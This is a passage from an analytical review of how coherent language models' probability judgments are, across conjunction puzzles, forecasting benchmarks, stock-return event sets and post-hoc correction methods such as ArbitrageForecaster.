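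GPT-5's training data presumably included the result of the 2020 election, and the instruction to ignore the result may not have prevented it from affecting the estimates. Imannezhad and colleagues therefore ran 100 sessions about the 2028 election, in which the Democratic and Republican candidates were unnamed. The share of conjunctions with an error fell to 12.9%, so exposure to the result does not explain why GPT-5 did better than people.

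### How people and models read the options

The standard objection to the Linda problem is that people may read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist". On that reading, "bank teller and feminist" is the more probable option if Linda, as a bank teller, would more likely than not be a feminist. A language model might well interpret the phrase the same way, because it learned from text written by people who do. The puzzle about Hercules has the same weakness, since "bad but well-groomed" may suggest that a dog described only as bad is badly groomed.

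Molnár, Fiser and Koblinger (2026) still raise this objection in *The conjunction fallacy in perception*. They complain that most studies use ambiguous stories, so they use visual tasks instead. But ambiguity cannot explain all the human errors, because most of Tversky and Kahneman's students still made the mistake with the "whether or not" wording. Imannezhad and colleagues cite later experiments in which the fallacy also persisted despite attempts to clarify the wording.

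There is less evidence for models. Imperatrice and colleagues varied the wording of their 30 scenarios but do not report separate results for clarified options. If Jev interpreted the plain option in the edited puzzle as excluding membership of the activist group, its 500 wrong answers could be coherent. But the original puzzle has the same structure, so we would still have to explain why Jev did not interpret it the same way. Jev may have already learned the answer to the original.

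The objection is much weaker for GPT-5's election answers. If GPT-5 had taken "Trump wins Nevada" to mean that he wins Nevada but loses Montana, its answer should have been close to zero, not 34%, because it gave him a 92% chance in Montana. The two candidates' probabilities in each state also added up to almost exactly 1. They would have added up to less if GPT-5 had read all the single-state questions this narrowly, because neither question would cover the cases where one candidate wins both states.

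A researcher can run a similar check on any conjunction puzzle by asking for three probabilities in separate sessions. Suppose a model gives 0.06 to "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" and 0.02 to "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist". The coherent answer to "Linda is a bank teller" is their sum, 0.08. An answer of 0.02 would suggest that the model read the plain claim as excluding feminists, and an answer of 0.04 would fit neither that reading nor the literal one.

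## Forecasting benchmarks

Forecasting questions largely avoid the risk of memorized answers that comes with published puzzles, because a model's training data cannot contain the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet. Many of them already come in series in which each claim is more specific than the last. They are also closer to ordinary use, since people ask models about future events such as next year's hurricanes.

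### How forecasting questions form chains

Many chains consist of rising thresholds. Yang and colleagues give the example of bitcoin's price at the end of 2026. Any price above $220,000 is also above $200,000, so exceeding the higher threshold cannot be more probable than exceeding the lower one.

When two claims differ only in their deadline, the one with the later deadline is more general. A hurricane that reaches Florida by the end of August 2027 has also done so by the end of September, so the September claim needs at least as high a probability. This holds only if the claim is that an event will happen by the deadline and the event cannot be undone, such as a hurricane's landfall or a price reaching some level at any time before the date. A landfall "in August" does not entail one "in September", and a bitcoin price above $200,000 at the end of 2026 does not entail one at the end of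 2027.

Adding conditions also makes a claim more specific. Fluri and colleagues point out that a football team cannot win the World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning in 2026 had to give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage to be consistent. Paleka and colleagues join pairs of questions with "and", for example asking whether the United States will regulate AI in energy management and Canada will adopt a national AI policy, both before 2028.

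These checks can be run without knowing the outcome. A Brier score for a question about 2028 can't be calculated until 2028, but a reversal shows today that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. Fluri and colleagues proposed such checks for models that might one day forecast better than any human, because human judgment could then no longer serve as the standard. Even if questions that are still open accidentally end up in a model's training data, the model cannot learn the answers from them, because there are none yet.

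### The first test used quantities

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in 2023. Their monotonicity test had 50 questions, each asked for the years 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The questions covered sports records, how many people will have done something (such as climbing Mount Everest), and running totals (such as new medicines approved in the United States). The researchers gave the models one worked example, had them reason before answering, and took the median of several runs.

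The answers were quantities rather than probabilities, so applying the monotonicity rule to them takes another step. Suppose a model's median estimate is that 9,000 people will have climbed Everest by 2032. The model then gives at least a 50% chance that the total will be 9,000 or more by that year. If the total reaches 9,000 by 2032, it will also have done so by 2036, so the claim for 2036 must get at least 50% too, and the median for 2036 cannot be lower than 9,000. Averages cannot fall between the two dates either, but the single most likely number can, even in a coherent forecast.

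GPT-3.5 Turbo had strong violations, meaning violation scores above 0.2, on 21 of the 50 questions (42%), and GPT-4 had them on 8 (16%). Swapping the forecasts for two neighboring years scores only 0.05, so the forecasts with strong violations were badly out of order.

The average violations, 0.23 and 0.11, are harder to interpret because a rank correlation penalizes ties. For example, a model might forecast that the number of people who have walked on the Moon will stay at 12 for the first four years and reach 16 in the last. Nothing is wrong with that forecast, but it scores 0.15 under the usual treatment of ties. Ties alone cannot raise a forecast's score above 0.2 (if all five values are equal, the correlation is undefined), so the counts of strong violations are more reliable than the averages.

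### Pairs of questions asked separately

Paleka and colleagues studied probabilities rather than quantities, using three sets of questions. The first had 242 usable questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two forecasting websites, that resolved between May and mid-August 2024. For the second, language models wrote questions from news articles published that July and August. Articles mostly report things that happened, so these questions would tend to resolve "yes". To balance them, GPT-4o wrote variants with a different company or place, such as turning a question about Tesla upgrading cars in China into one about Ford in the United States. The events in the first two sets came after the training cutoffs of all the models tested, so no model could get a pair right by remembering the outcomes. The third set, also written by GPT-4o, had 900 questions that resolve by 2028.

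For the entailment check, GPT-4o took each question and wrote a second one whose answer must be yes whenever the answer to the first is yes. Another call to GPT-4o then rejected pairs that were equivalent, that needed an extra assumption, or in which the second question was merely vaguer. In one example from the instructions for this step, "At least half of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050" does not entail that Asia will have at least 3 billion people, because the world's population could shrink. In another, an epidemic defined as more than 15 infections per 100,000 people does entail one defined as more than 10.

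One of the instructions' valid examples is that a computer that can receive emails must be connected to the internet, but a computer on an office network could receive internal email without an internet connection. Some pairs that passed this check may therefore not be true entailments.

The models received each question separately, with its full resolution rules and dates but no news articles. Each check used 200 sets of questions from the forecasting sites and 300 from the news. The table shows how often three models failed each check, with the entailment check in the first row. For probabilities near the middle of the scale, a failure means an error of about ten percentage points or more.

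| Check | o1-mini, forecasting sites | o1-mini, news | GPT-4o mini, news | GPT-4o, questions for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A entails B | 27% | 18% | 10% | 7% |
| "A and B" | 24% | 23% | 20% | 23% |
| "A or B" | 48% | 48% | 13% | 36% |
| Two wordings of one question | 56% | 53% | 27% | 37% |
| A claim and its negation | 58% | 52% | 43% | 49% |
| A, B given A, and both | 41% | 66% | 88% | 66% |

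All three models failed the entailment check much less often than the negation check. The entailment check is less strict, so this difference doesn't show that the models understand entailment better than negation. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to exactly 1, so an error in either direction counts as a failure. Entailment only requires that a claim be no more probable than what it entails, and a model can meet that requirement with probabilities that are far from right.

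The paraphrase check is a fairer comparison because it scores the gap between two answers the same way the entailment check does, except that it counts a gap in either direction as a failure. An entailment pair fails only if the specific claim gets the higher probability. A model that couldn't tell which question in an entailment pair was more general, and rated the two as if they were paraphrases, would therefore fail the entailment check about half as often as the paraphrase check.

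A model that ignored the entailment would be expected to fail about half as often as it does on paraphrases. For o1-mini on questions from the forecasting sites, half the paraphrase rate is 28%, and it failed 27% of the entailment checks, so it did no better than such a model. It did better on the news questions, where half the paraphrase rate is 26.5% and it failed 18%. The corresponding figures are 13.5% and 10% for GPT-4o mini, and 18.5% and 7% for GPT-4o on the 2028 questions. The comparison is rough, because a question and its consequence differ more in wording than two paraphrases do, and because some of the entailments may be faulty. But it suggests that many of o1-mini's failures came from giving very different numbers to similar questions. That would also explain why it did worse than GPT-4o mini, despite being trained to reason before answering.

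The "and" and "or" checks also test entailments, since "A and B" entails A, and A entails "A or B". But each check also tests a second limit, such as the rule that the probability of "A or B" cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities of A and B. The published rates combine both kinds of failure, so they don't show how often a model rated a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts.

### All outcomes in one prompt

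The results from Prophet Arena look much better. Yang and colleagues evaluated models on 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi, about three quarters of them in sports. They calculated a logical chain score, the average share of neighboring claims in the right order, for 21 models and settings.

| Model | Logical chain score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.999 |
| o4-mini | 0.998 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.995 |
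| GPT-5, medium effort | 0.990 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.987 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 0.962 |
| GPT-4o | 0.930 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 0.901 |

GPT-5 at high effort put about one pair in a thousand in the wrong order, and Grok-3-Mini, the lowest scorer, about one in ten. More reasoning helped GPT-5, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.990 without reasoning, while the reasoning model o3-mini scored only 0.930.

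Yang and colleagues take these results as a sign of mature logical reasoning, but their prompt made the task easy. They used joint elicitation, listing all the possible outcomes of an event in one prompt and asking for a probability for each in a single reply. A model answering a question about bitcoin therefore had the whole list of thresholds in its context, along with the numbers it had already written.

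The prompt also included the latest market price of each outcome, which can be read as a probability. Traders can profit whenever a higher threshold costs more than a lower one, so these prices should nearly always be in the right order, except where a price is out of date because few people are trading. The prompt told the models not to rely on market data alone, but a model that copied the prices would score close to 1. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had models forecast without market prices to see how this affected accuracy. Chain scores from those forecasts would help show how much of the order came from the prices.

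Ties also count as correct. If bitcoin is far below $200,000 shortly before the deadline, a model can reasonably give 1% to every threshold above $200,000, and every pair of those thresholds passes.

Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the chains, so some of them could be wrong. The near-perfect scores suggest that few are, at least among pairs where a mistake would have reversed the order. A sensible forecaster could not have scored 0.999 if many of the chains had run in the wrong direction. The scores don't show whether Gemini missed chains, and it was probably more likely to miss chains whose entailments are less obvious than those in a list of prices.

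### The same questions, separately and together

In a 2026 experiment, *From Prompts to Posteriors* compared eliciting probabilities separately with eliciting them jointly. It used questions from the June 2026 edition of ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new forecasting questions. One question was whether the film *Spider-Man: Beyond the Spider-Verse* would score 95% or higher on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, and raising or lowering that threshold produces a series of related questions. The researchers built ten scenarios for each of three rules: monotonicity, probabilities summing to 1, and equal probabilities for two wordings of the same event.

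The study tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. When each question was asked in a separate chat, the failure rate was above 50% for nearly every combination of model and rule. When all the questions in a scenario were asked in the same chat, Gemini failed 3 of its 30 scenarios and Gemma failed 1. Qwen, the oldest of the three and the only one that does not reason before answering, also improved.

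The failure rates for separate chats are much higher than those Paleka and colleagues found for entailment. One reason is that this test counted errors of any size, because even a one-point reversal allows a Dutch book. The test also used only ten scenarios per rule, so a model that fails 5 of them could plausibly have a true failure rate from about 20% to 80%.

Still, the difference between the two settings is large, so Prophet Arena's high scores may be weak evidence of coherence across separate sessions. Gemini 2.5 Pro put 99.5% of pairs in order on Prophet Arena and was nearly as coherent here when it could see its earlier answers, but it often failed when it couldn't.

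The paper concludes that models can apply the rules of probability but lack a common representation that persists from one chat to another. Random variation could produce part of this pattern, because it can reverse the order of two close estimates made in separate chats, while a model that sees its earlier answers can keep them in order. Asking each question several times would help distinguish the two explanations. None of the three models is among the strongest available in late 2026, so newer models could do better in separate chats.

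### Violations and accuracy

A coherence test could give an early estimate of accuracy if models with more violations also made worse forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested this idea by comparing each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score. They used models from the GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 families, most of them both with and without written reasoning. Since a lower Brier score is better, a positive correlation means less coherent forecasters were also less accurate.

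| What Paleka and colleagues compared with the Brier score | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment violations | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Negation violations | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conditional-probability violations | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Errors on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Entailment violations were a weak predictor of forecasting accuracy. Across the models, errors on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge that involves no forecasting, correlated slightly more strongly with the Brier score than entailment violations did on both sets of questions.

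The correlations are also uncertain. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, so at most 14 remained. With 14 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.82. The real uncertainty is greater, because several of the forecasters were the same model with different prompts.

The conditional-probability check did much better. Unlike the entailment check, it catches a model that answers 50% to everything. It also requires an exact equality, so it can detect errors that leave a pair of nested claims in the right order. Paleka and colleagues caution that better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, which accounts for part of the correlation. In a separate experiment, they corrected a forecaster's answers to make them more coherent on particular checks, but its accuracy did not reliably improve.

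In Prophet Arena's published scores, the share of pairs in the wrong order has essentially no correlation with the Brier score (about −0.04 across the 21 models and settings with a chain score). DeepSeek-R1 had by far the worst Brier score, 0.303, but a good chain score of 0.987. Grok-3-Mini had the worst chain score, but its Brier score of 0.189 was close to the best, GPT-5's 0.184. Leaving out DeepSeek-R1 raises the correlation only to 0.09. However, most of the chain scores are so close to 1 that they could hardly have predicted differences in Brier score.

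There is also a mathematical reason to expect only a weak link between coherence and accuracy. If a model's answers vary randomly around its true estimates with a standard deviation of 0.05, it will put many pairs of claims with similar probabilities in the wrong order, but the variation adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to its expected Brier score. Knowledge of the events affects accuracy far more, so a well-informed model with slightly noisy answers can have many small violations and still forecast better than a perfectly coherent model that knows very little.

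## Event sets whose logic is fixed by construction

The forecasting tests usually relied on a language model to determine whether one question entailed another, and that model could be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by building all the events from the same parts. If a number must fall into one of four bins, for example, "bin 1" entails "bin 1 or 2", which entails "bin 1, 2 or 3", whatever the number measures. A table that assigns each label to a category also fixes which claims entail which, as does a rule stated in a story.

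The construction has to fix the logical relation between the claims that the test compares. The two-step questions in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* only partly meet this condition. The full question and its easier version have the same correct answer, but a model may answer them differently. Its two answers then can't both be right, so neither entails the other, and some of the violations that the paper counts may not be violations.

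### Fourteen events from four bins

Andrews and Sarkar built their events from stock returns. They sampled 100 stock-days, two stocks on each of 50 dates between August and December 2025. Each prompt listed a stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, without naming the company. The next day's return could fall into one of four bins: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or at least 1.

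Four bins can be combined into 16 events, or 14 without the impossible event and the certain one: four single bins, six pairs and four triples. Each single bin is part of three pairs and three triples, and each pair is part of two triples, so the set contains 36 nested pairs of events. The models judged each event in a separate session and answered to four decimal places.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This profit equals the smallest amount by which the most-changed answer must move to make a model's answers coherent, which averaged 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 for Mistral. The 13 models in between included much stronger ones than GPT-OSS-120B, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so general ability did not determine coherence on this task.

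Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Next-day returns are very hard to predict, which left little room for differences. If the scaled returns followed a standard normal distribution, a forecaster who used that distribution every day would score about 0.205 on these 14 events.

More coherent models were usually more accurate too, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is much stronger than the link between entailment violations and accuracy on either forecasting benchmark. Some models' training data may have covered the test dates, and a model that had memorized the outcomes would be both accurate and coherent. But the prompts hid the company's name, so memorization probably explains little of the correlation.

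### What the profit leaves out

The guaranteed profit combines every rule that applies to the 14 events, so it doesn't show how often a model broke the monotonicity rule. In one example from the paper, a model gave these answers:

| Next day's scaled return | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| From −1 to 0 | 0.4000 |
| From 0 to 1 | 0.3833 |
| From −1 to 1 | 0.8167 |

The first two probabilities sum to 0.7833, so the third is too high by 0.0334. A bettor who spreads the stake evenly over the three events can guarantee a profit of a third of that excess, about 0.011. But each narrower event has a lower probability than the wider one, as monotonicity requires.

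Andrews and Sarkar do not report the nested pairs separately, but their profits limit how large the reversals could have been. The largest reversal between two nested events is at most twice the profit. For GPT-OSS-120B, the largest reversal therefore averaged no more than 0.4 percentage points. The limit for Mistral is 40 points, which is too high to be informative. A model that answered 50% every time would allow a profit of 0.25 without any reversals.

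Another of their experiments, which shows how much a stricter rule adds, used sets of eight events about two stocks, A and B. Four events were the bins for A, and the other four each combined a bin for A with a bin for B, such as "A falls below −1 and B rises above 1".

In some sets, each combined event used a different bin of A. Coherence requires only that the probabilities of A's four bins sum to 1 and that no combined event is more probable than its bin of A (the monotonicity rule). In the other sets, the four combined events paired the same bin of A with each of B's four bins, so their probabilities must also sum to the probability of that bin of A.

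The second kind of set gave GPT-OSS-120B's bettor about 0.001 more profit. A similar experiment with one stock over two days gave 0.002 more, an increase equal to the average profit in the main test. Because the sets were the same size, the number of events cannot explain the increase. The model was worse at making several probabilities add up to another than at keeping them in order.

### Counting the same returns in separate sessions

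In the example, the answers 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 match 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, and the prompt listed 60 past returns. The model, presumably GPT-OSS-120B, therefore seems to have counted how many returns fell in each range and used the share as its forecast. If so, it miscounted in at least one session, because 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49.

A miscount that recurs in every run would also explain why averaging five runs barely helped. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so random variation was not the main cause of its incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar added the number of past returns in each bin to the prompt, which would greatly reduce the counting required, the profit fell.

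However, the profit was much larger when the model was told to count the returns and then adjust the shares using its own judgment, possibly because the adjustments differed between sessions. Naming the company increased the profit slightly, and adding a news headline about the company increased it more. Extra information can improve a forecast, but here it also gave the model more to interpret separately for each event.

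Irrelevant information caused incoherence too. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven remarks from the person asking, and most significantly increased the profit, some about tenfold. The two with the largest effects were an admission of ignorance followed by a gut feeling of "around 70%", and "I'm feeling really optimistic about this". Even mentioning a morning coffee or a phone battery at 70% had an effect.

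A remark like this could make the probabilities much less coherent without reversing any nested pair. Suppose the 70% guess pulls every answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. The four bins, which should sum to 1, now sum to 0.9 + 4 × 0.07 = 1.18. That allows a guaranteed profit of at least 0.045, more than twenty times GPT-OSS-120B's average. But the order of the answers stays the same, because each moves the same fraction of the way to 70%. A remark can create a reversal only if it affects some answers more strongly than others.

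### Why joint and separate questions disagree

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events in one prompt, the profit for GPT-OSS-120B fell almost to zero, to about the size of rounding errors. Asking about an event together with its complement also reduced the profit. But pairing events with no such simple connection increased it, so a second question makes a model more coherent only if the questions are related in a way the model can use.

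A model shown all 14 events together can estimate the probabilities of the four bins and add them to get the other ten. If it miscounts the returns in one bin, the mistake affects every event that includes that bin, but the answers are still consistent with each other. In separate sessions, the model has to estimate each event from scratch, so a miscount in one session doesn't affect the other answers. Asking about the events together can therefore make the answers coherent without making any of them more accurate.

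Nested thresholds make the joint task even easier. *From Prompts to Posteriors* used ten series of six questions, such as whether Russia would control at least 70%, 75% and so on up to 95% of the Donbass at the end of October 2026. Each series runs from the most general question to the most specific. If the single chat kept that order, the model could stay consistent just by never giving a number higher than the last one.

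In separate chats, the models made large errors on these questions.

| Model | More general question | More specific question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Russia holds at least 70% of the Donbass: 60% | Russia holds at least 75%: 80% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Russia holds at least 70% of the Donbass: 70% | Russia holds at least 75%: 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nvidia closes below $150 in 2026: 80% | Nvidia closes below $140: 90% |
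| Qwen 2.5 32B | Nvidia closes below $140 in 2026: 30% | Nvidia closes below $130: 60% |

These examples were chosen to illustrate violations, so they don't show how large the typical error was. The scoring was also strict. Six claims make 15 pairs, and a reversal in any pair counted as a failure for the whole series. This is another reason the failure rates in separate chats were so much higher than those Paleka and colleagues found for single pairs.

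Random variation also reverses fewer pairs when the answers come from one reply, because correlated errors partly cancel when the answers are compared. Independent errors reversed 24% of pairs in the earlier example. Errors with a correlation of 0.9 would reverse only about 1%, even though each answer would vary just as much.

So a coherent reply may not reflect a fixed set of estimates. Lei and Cooper point out that when a model answers several questions together, it can be confident about each number given the ones before it, even though the whole set changes from run to run. A joint test therefore needs repeated runs too. For example, a model might give a Florida hurricane 40% and a major one 20% in one run, then 60% and 35% in the next. Each reply obeys the rule, but the 35% for a major hurricane in the second run is close to the 40% for any hurricane in the first.

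*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves that training a model to predict text can make its answers depend on wording alone, an effect that neither miscounting nor random variation explains. Suppose that in a collection of text, one author always asserts a claim and another always denies it. The two write equally often, the first in a formal style 80% of the time and the second in a casual style 80% of the time. A model that predicted this text perfectly would give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal prompt and 0.2 after a casual one.

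Within either style, the model's probabilities are coherent, because a weighted average of two coherent sets of opinions is also coherent. Across styles, it assigns two different probabilities to the same claim, so a bettor could guarantee a profit of 0.3 per unit staked. More text of the same kind wouldn't fix this, since the model already predicts it perfectly. The training objective scores each prediction in its own context and does not compare answers across contexts.

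Dragonevskiy accepts that the model is not reasoning badly about the text, because style is evidence about who wrote it. The problem arises when a user chooses the style, since that choice is not evidence of whether the claim is true. The theorem covers one claim written in two styles, but a similar effect could lead a model to give a specific claim a higher probability than the broader claim it implies. For example, a question about a major hurricane might resemble dramatic news reports, while a question about any hurricane might resemble dry storm statistics.

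It is unclear how much of the incoherence in real models comes from this. The proof assumes an idealized collection of text and a perfect predictor, while the chat models in these experiments had further training. In tests of models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Dragonevskiy found that answers within one question format were close to coherent, but bets across formats, or on a claim and its negation, could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. The theorem could explain differences between formats but not negation errors within one format.

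### Labels inside categories

Specific labels grouped into broad categories allow a similar comparison on ordinary text. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) uses 2,500 short texts from three collections in which every specific label belongs to one broad category. One collection contains user requests with 150 possible purposes, grouped into ten domains. A request with a given purpose must belong to that purpose's domain, so a domain's probability should equal the sum of the probabilities of its purposes.

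The study tested Jev, the typed-decision model from earlier sections, and Laya, a similar but open model with about 421 million parameters. Both assign probabilities that sum to 1 across the options in each question, so a single answer can't be incoherent in that respect. Joy compared answers to different questions. One question asked for the domain, and another asked for the purpose from all 150 purposes. Ten more questions each asked the model to assume a particular domain and choose among its purposes.

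Disagreement here is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so it is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with no overlap. The average disagreement between the stated domain probabilities and the sums over purposes ranged across the three collections from 0.22 to 0.35 for Jev and from 0.42 to 0.69 for Laya. Both models moved a large part of their probability to different categories when the list of options changed.

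Some of this disagreement may have arisen because the models didn't know the entailments. The table fixes them, but the question about the 150 purposes didn't say which domain each belonged to. A model might reasonably put a request about exchange rates under banking when the table has it under travel. Laya also adjusts its probabilities by an amount that depends on how many options a question has, so this adjustment may have caused some of its disagreement. Naming the domain next to every purpose would be a fairer test.

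Joy also rebuilt each purpose's probability by multiplying its domain's probability by its probability within that domain. For the user requests, choosing the purpose with the highest rebuilt probability reduced Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points but increased Laya's by 21.3. Jev's accuracy also fell and Laya's also rose for the other two collections. So when the direct and rebuilt probabilities favor different purposes, the disagreement doesn't show which answer to trust.

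### Answers rebuilt from a model's own parts

Potash made the same kind of comparison with seven current language models, using stories whose rules determine the correct probabilities. In one story, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and the prompt gives their track records. By the rules of the story, a certain gazette has a 0.258 chance of being careful. The plant's chance of closing is 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance is

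0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Each model estimated all these quantities in separate sessions. Potash then combined the model's estimates of the parts in this way and compared the result with the model's direct answer about the plant, which it should equal.

The study measures the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of a claim's odds, where the odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, but much less near 0% or 100%. The largest average gap, 0.37, is the difference between 50% and 59%, or between 5% and 7%. The table shows the average gap over 90 items and, in the last column, the average on the hardest kind of item, described below.

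| Model | Average gap, log-odds | Average gap, percentage points | Reasoning tokens per answer | Gap on conjunctions with verbal evidence, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 400 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 500 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 16,900 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 7,200 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 4,400 | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 6,700 | 0.44 |
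| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 1,100 | 0.80 |

In Potash's test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were coherent to within two points on average, although no session showed them their answers from other sessions. Models questioned in separate chats therefore don't always fail as badly as *From Prompts to Posteriors* found. But every session in Potash's test included the same records, so a model could work out its answers from the same evidence each time. The question in *From Prompts to Posteriors* about Russia's control of the Donbass came with no evidence. Potash also tested newer models, so the two studies don't show whether the shared records or the better models made the difference.

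The items most relevant to the monotonicity rule have a conjunction as their target. Potash took claims that combine several facts, had a model split them into parts, and replaced the real names with invented ones. One target is that an American publisher in a certain building publishes a certain author's books, and that those books cover subjects such as the Cold War. The target is true only if every part is true, so it entails each part.

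In this example, the correct probability that the publisher publishes the author's books is 0.487. If it does, the whole claim has a probability of 0.939, so the answer rebuilt from these parts is 0.487 × 0.939, or about 0.46. A rebuilt answer can never exceed the probability of the part, because it is that probability multiplied by a number no greater than 1. A direct answer can exceed it even when the error is small. A model with the right probability for the part would break the monotonicity rule by answering 0.49 for the whole claim, which is only about 0.13 higher in log-odds than the correct answer.

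The gaps were largest on these items when the prompt described the sources' reliability in words such as "almost always correct" instead of numbers. Their direction varied. With numbers in the prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers averaged 0.22 higher than its rebuilt ones, as expected from a model that overrates conjunctions. With words, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers were 0.32 lower than its rebuilt ones.

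Haiku's pattern is not clear evidence of the conjunction fallacy. These averages include answers rebuilt from a source's reliability, which the target claim does not entail. Across all of Haiku's large gaps, the direct answer was usually closer to the truth than the rebuilt one, so the larger errors may have been in its estimates of the parts. The clearest check would be to count how often a model rated a whole claim as more probable than one of its parts, but Potash reports only the gaps.

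For every model, the direct answers were two to five times further from the truth, in log-odds, when the gap exceeded 0.5 than when it was at most 0.1. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The gap is still useful, because a user can measure it without knowing the truth. The rebuilt answer was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, so it was not a reliable replacement.

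Longer reasoning did not predict smaller gaps. DeepSeek V4-Pro used over thirty times as many reasoning tokens per answer as Claude Opus 5.5 but was no more coherent. Those two models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared three wordings of the same question for each model. The wordings that led to more reasoning had neither larger nor smaller gaps. Each model ran at only one effort setting, so this comparison doesn't show what would happen if a user raised it. Higher effort did make GPT-5 more coherent on Prophet Arena, but there the model saw all the outcomes at once and could use the extra reasoning to compare them.

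## Attempts to make the probabilities coherent

Researchers have tried to remove incoherence by correcting a model's answers, asking for them in a different way and changing the model's training. The results also provide evidence about the cause. If random variation were the main cause, averaging repeated answers should remove most of the incoherence, but averaging barely helped GPT-OSS-120B on the stock-return questions. Asking that model about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all its incoherence, so it can apply the rules of probability when related events are presented together.

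### Correcting a chain after the fact

The easiest repair is to edit the model's answers without changing the model. In the hurricane chain, the 0.40 for any Florida hurricane and the 0.46 for a major one are both replaced with their average, 0.43. The table shows the summed squared error of the two forecasts before and after the change.

| Florida in 2027 | 0.40 and 0.46 | 0.43 and 0.43 | Improvement |
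|---|---|---|---|
| No hurricane | 0.3716 | 0.3698 | 0.0018 |
| Hurricanes, none of them major | 0.5716 | 0.5098 | 0.0618 |
| A major hurricane | 0.6516 | 0.6498 | 0.0018 |

The error falls in every case. For a violation of size d, it falls by d²/2 if both claims are true or both are false, and by d + d²/2 if only the general claim is true.

In longer chains, after averaging two answers that are out of order, the user has to check the neighboring answers again and add any that are still out of order to the average. For example, the answers 0.40, 0.46, 0.45 and 0.44 all become 0.4375. In the hurricane chain, the first and last answers stay at 0.85 and 0.12.

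Predd and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007). It applies to strictly proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, under which forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they hold. For any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. The proof assumed that the score changes continuously with the forecast and is the sum of the scores for each event. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, notes that later work dropped the assumption about sums and shows that a weaker condition can replace continuity.

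The theorem guarantees that some coherent replacement is better, but not that every one is. Lowering the estimate for a major hurricane to 0.40 also restores the rule, but if a major hurricane strikes, the summed error rises from 0.6516 to 0.72. The right replacement also depends on how error is measured. If a model gives 0.06 to a specific claim and 0.01 to a general one, the right replacement for both is 0.035 under squared error and about 0.025 under the logarithmic measure.

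The guaranteed gain is also tiny. For the Florida pair it is 0.0018 over the two forecasts, or 0.0009 on the Brier score, and even a ten-point violation guarantees a gain of only 0.0025. If the evidence supported a 10% chance of a Florida hurricane, answering 0.43 would add about 0.11 to the expected Brier score for that question, over a hundred times the guaranteed gain. The correction is also little help in identifying the cause, since it works equally well on noise, misreadings and mistaken beliefs.

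### Checking each question against related ones

Paleka and colleagues automated this kind of correction in a system called ArbitrageForecaster. The system generates questions logically related to the original and asks a base model about each of them separately. It then replaces the answers with the coherent probabilities that the trader in the logarithmic measure would choose. Its forecast is the corrected probability for the original question.

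The corrected answers can still be incoherent because each question gets its own set of related questions. Suppose the system checks "a major hurricane in Florida" against "a hurricane in Florida" and lowers its estimate from 0.46 to 0.43. When asked about "a hurricane in Florida", it might instead check that claim against "a hurricane in the United States", find no violation and keep 0.40. The more specific claim would still be rated more likely, by three points instead of six. Applying the system to its own corrected answers would halve the gap again, but if each check involves two questions, every extra round doubles the number of calls.

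Paleka and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the base model and ran up to four rounds of correction. They corrected for negations, for paraphrases, and for the rule that a forecast should equal the average of the forecasts given that some other event does and doesn't happen, weighted by how likely each case is. They did not try correcting for entailment.

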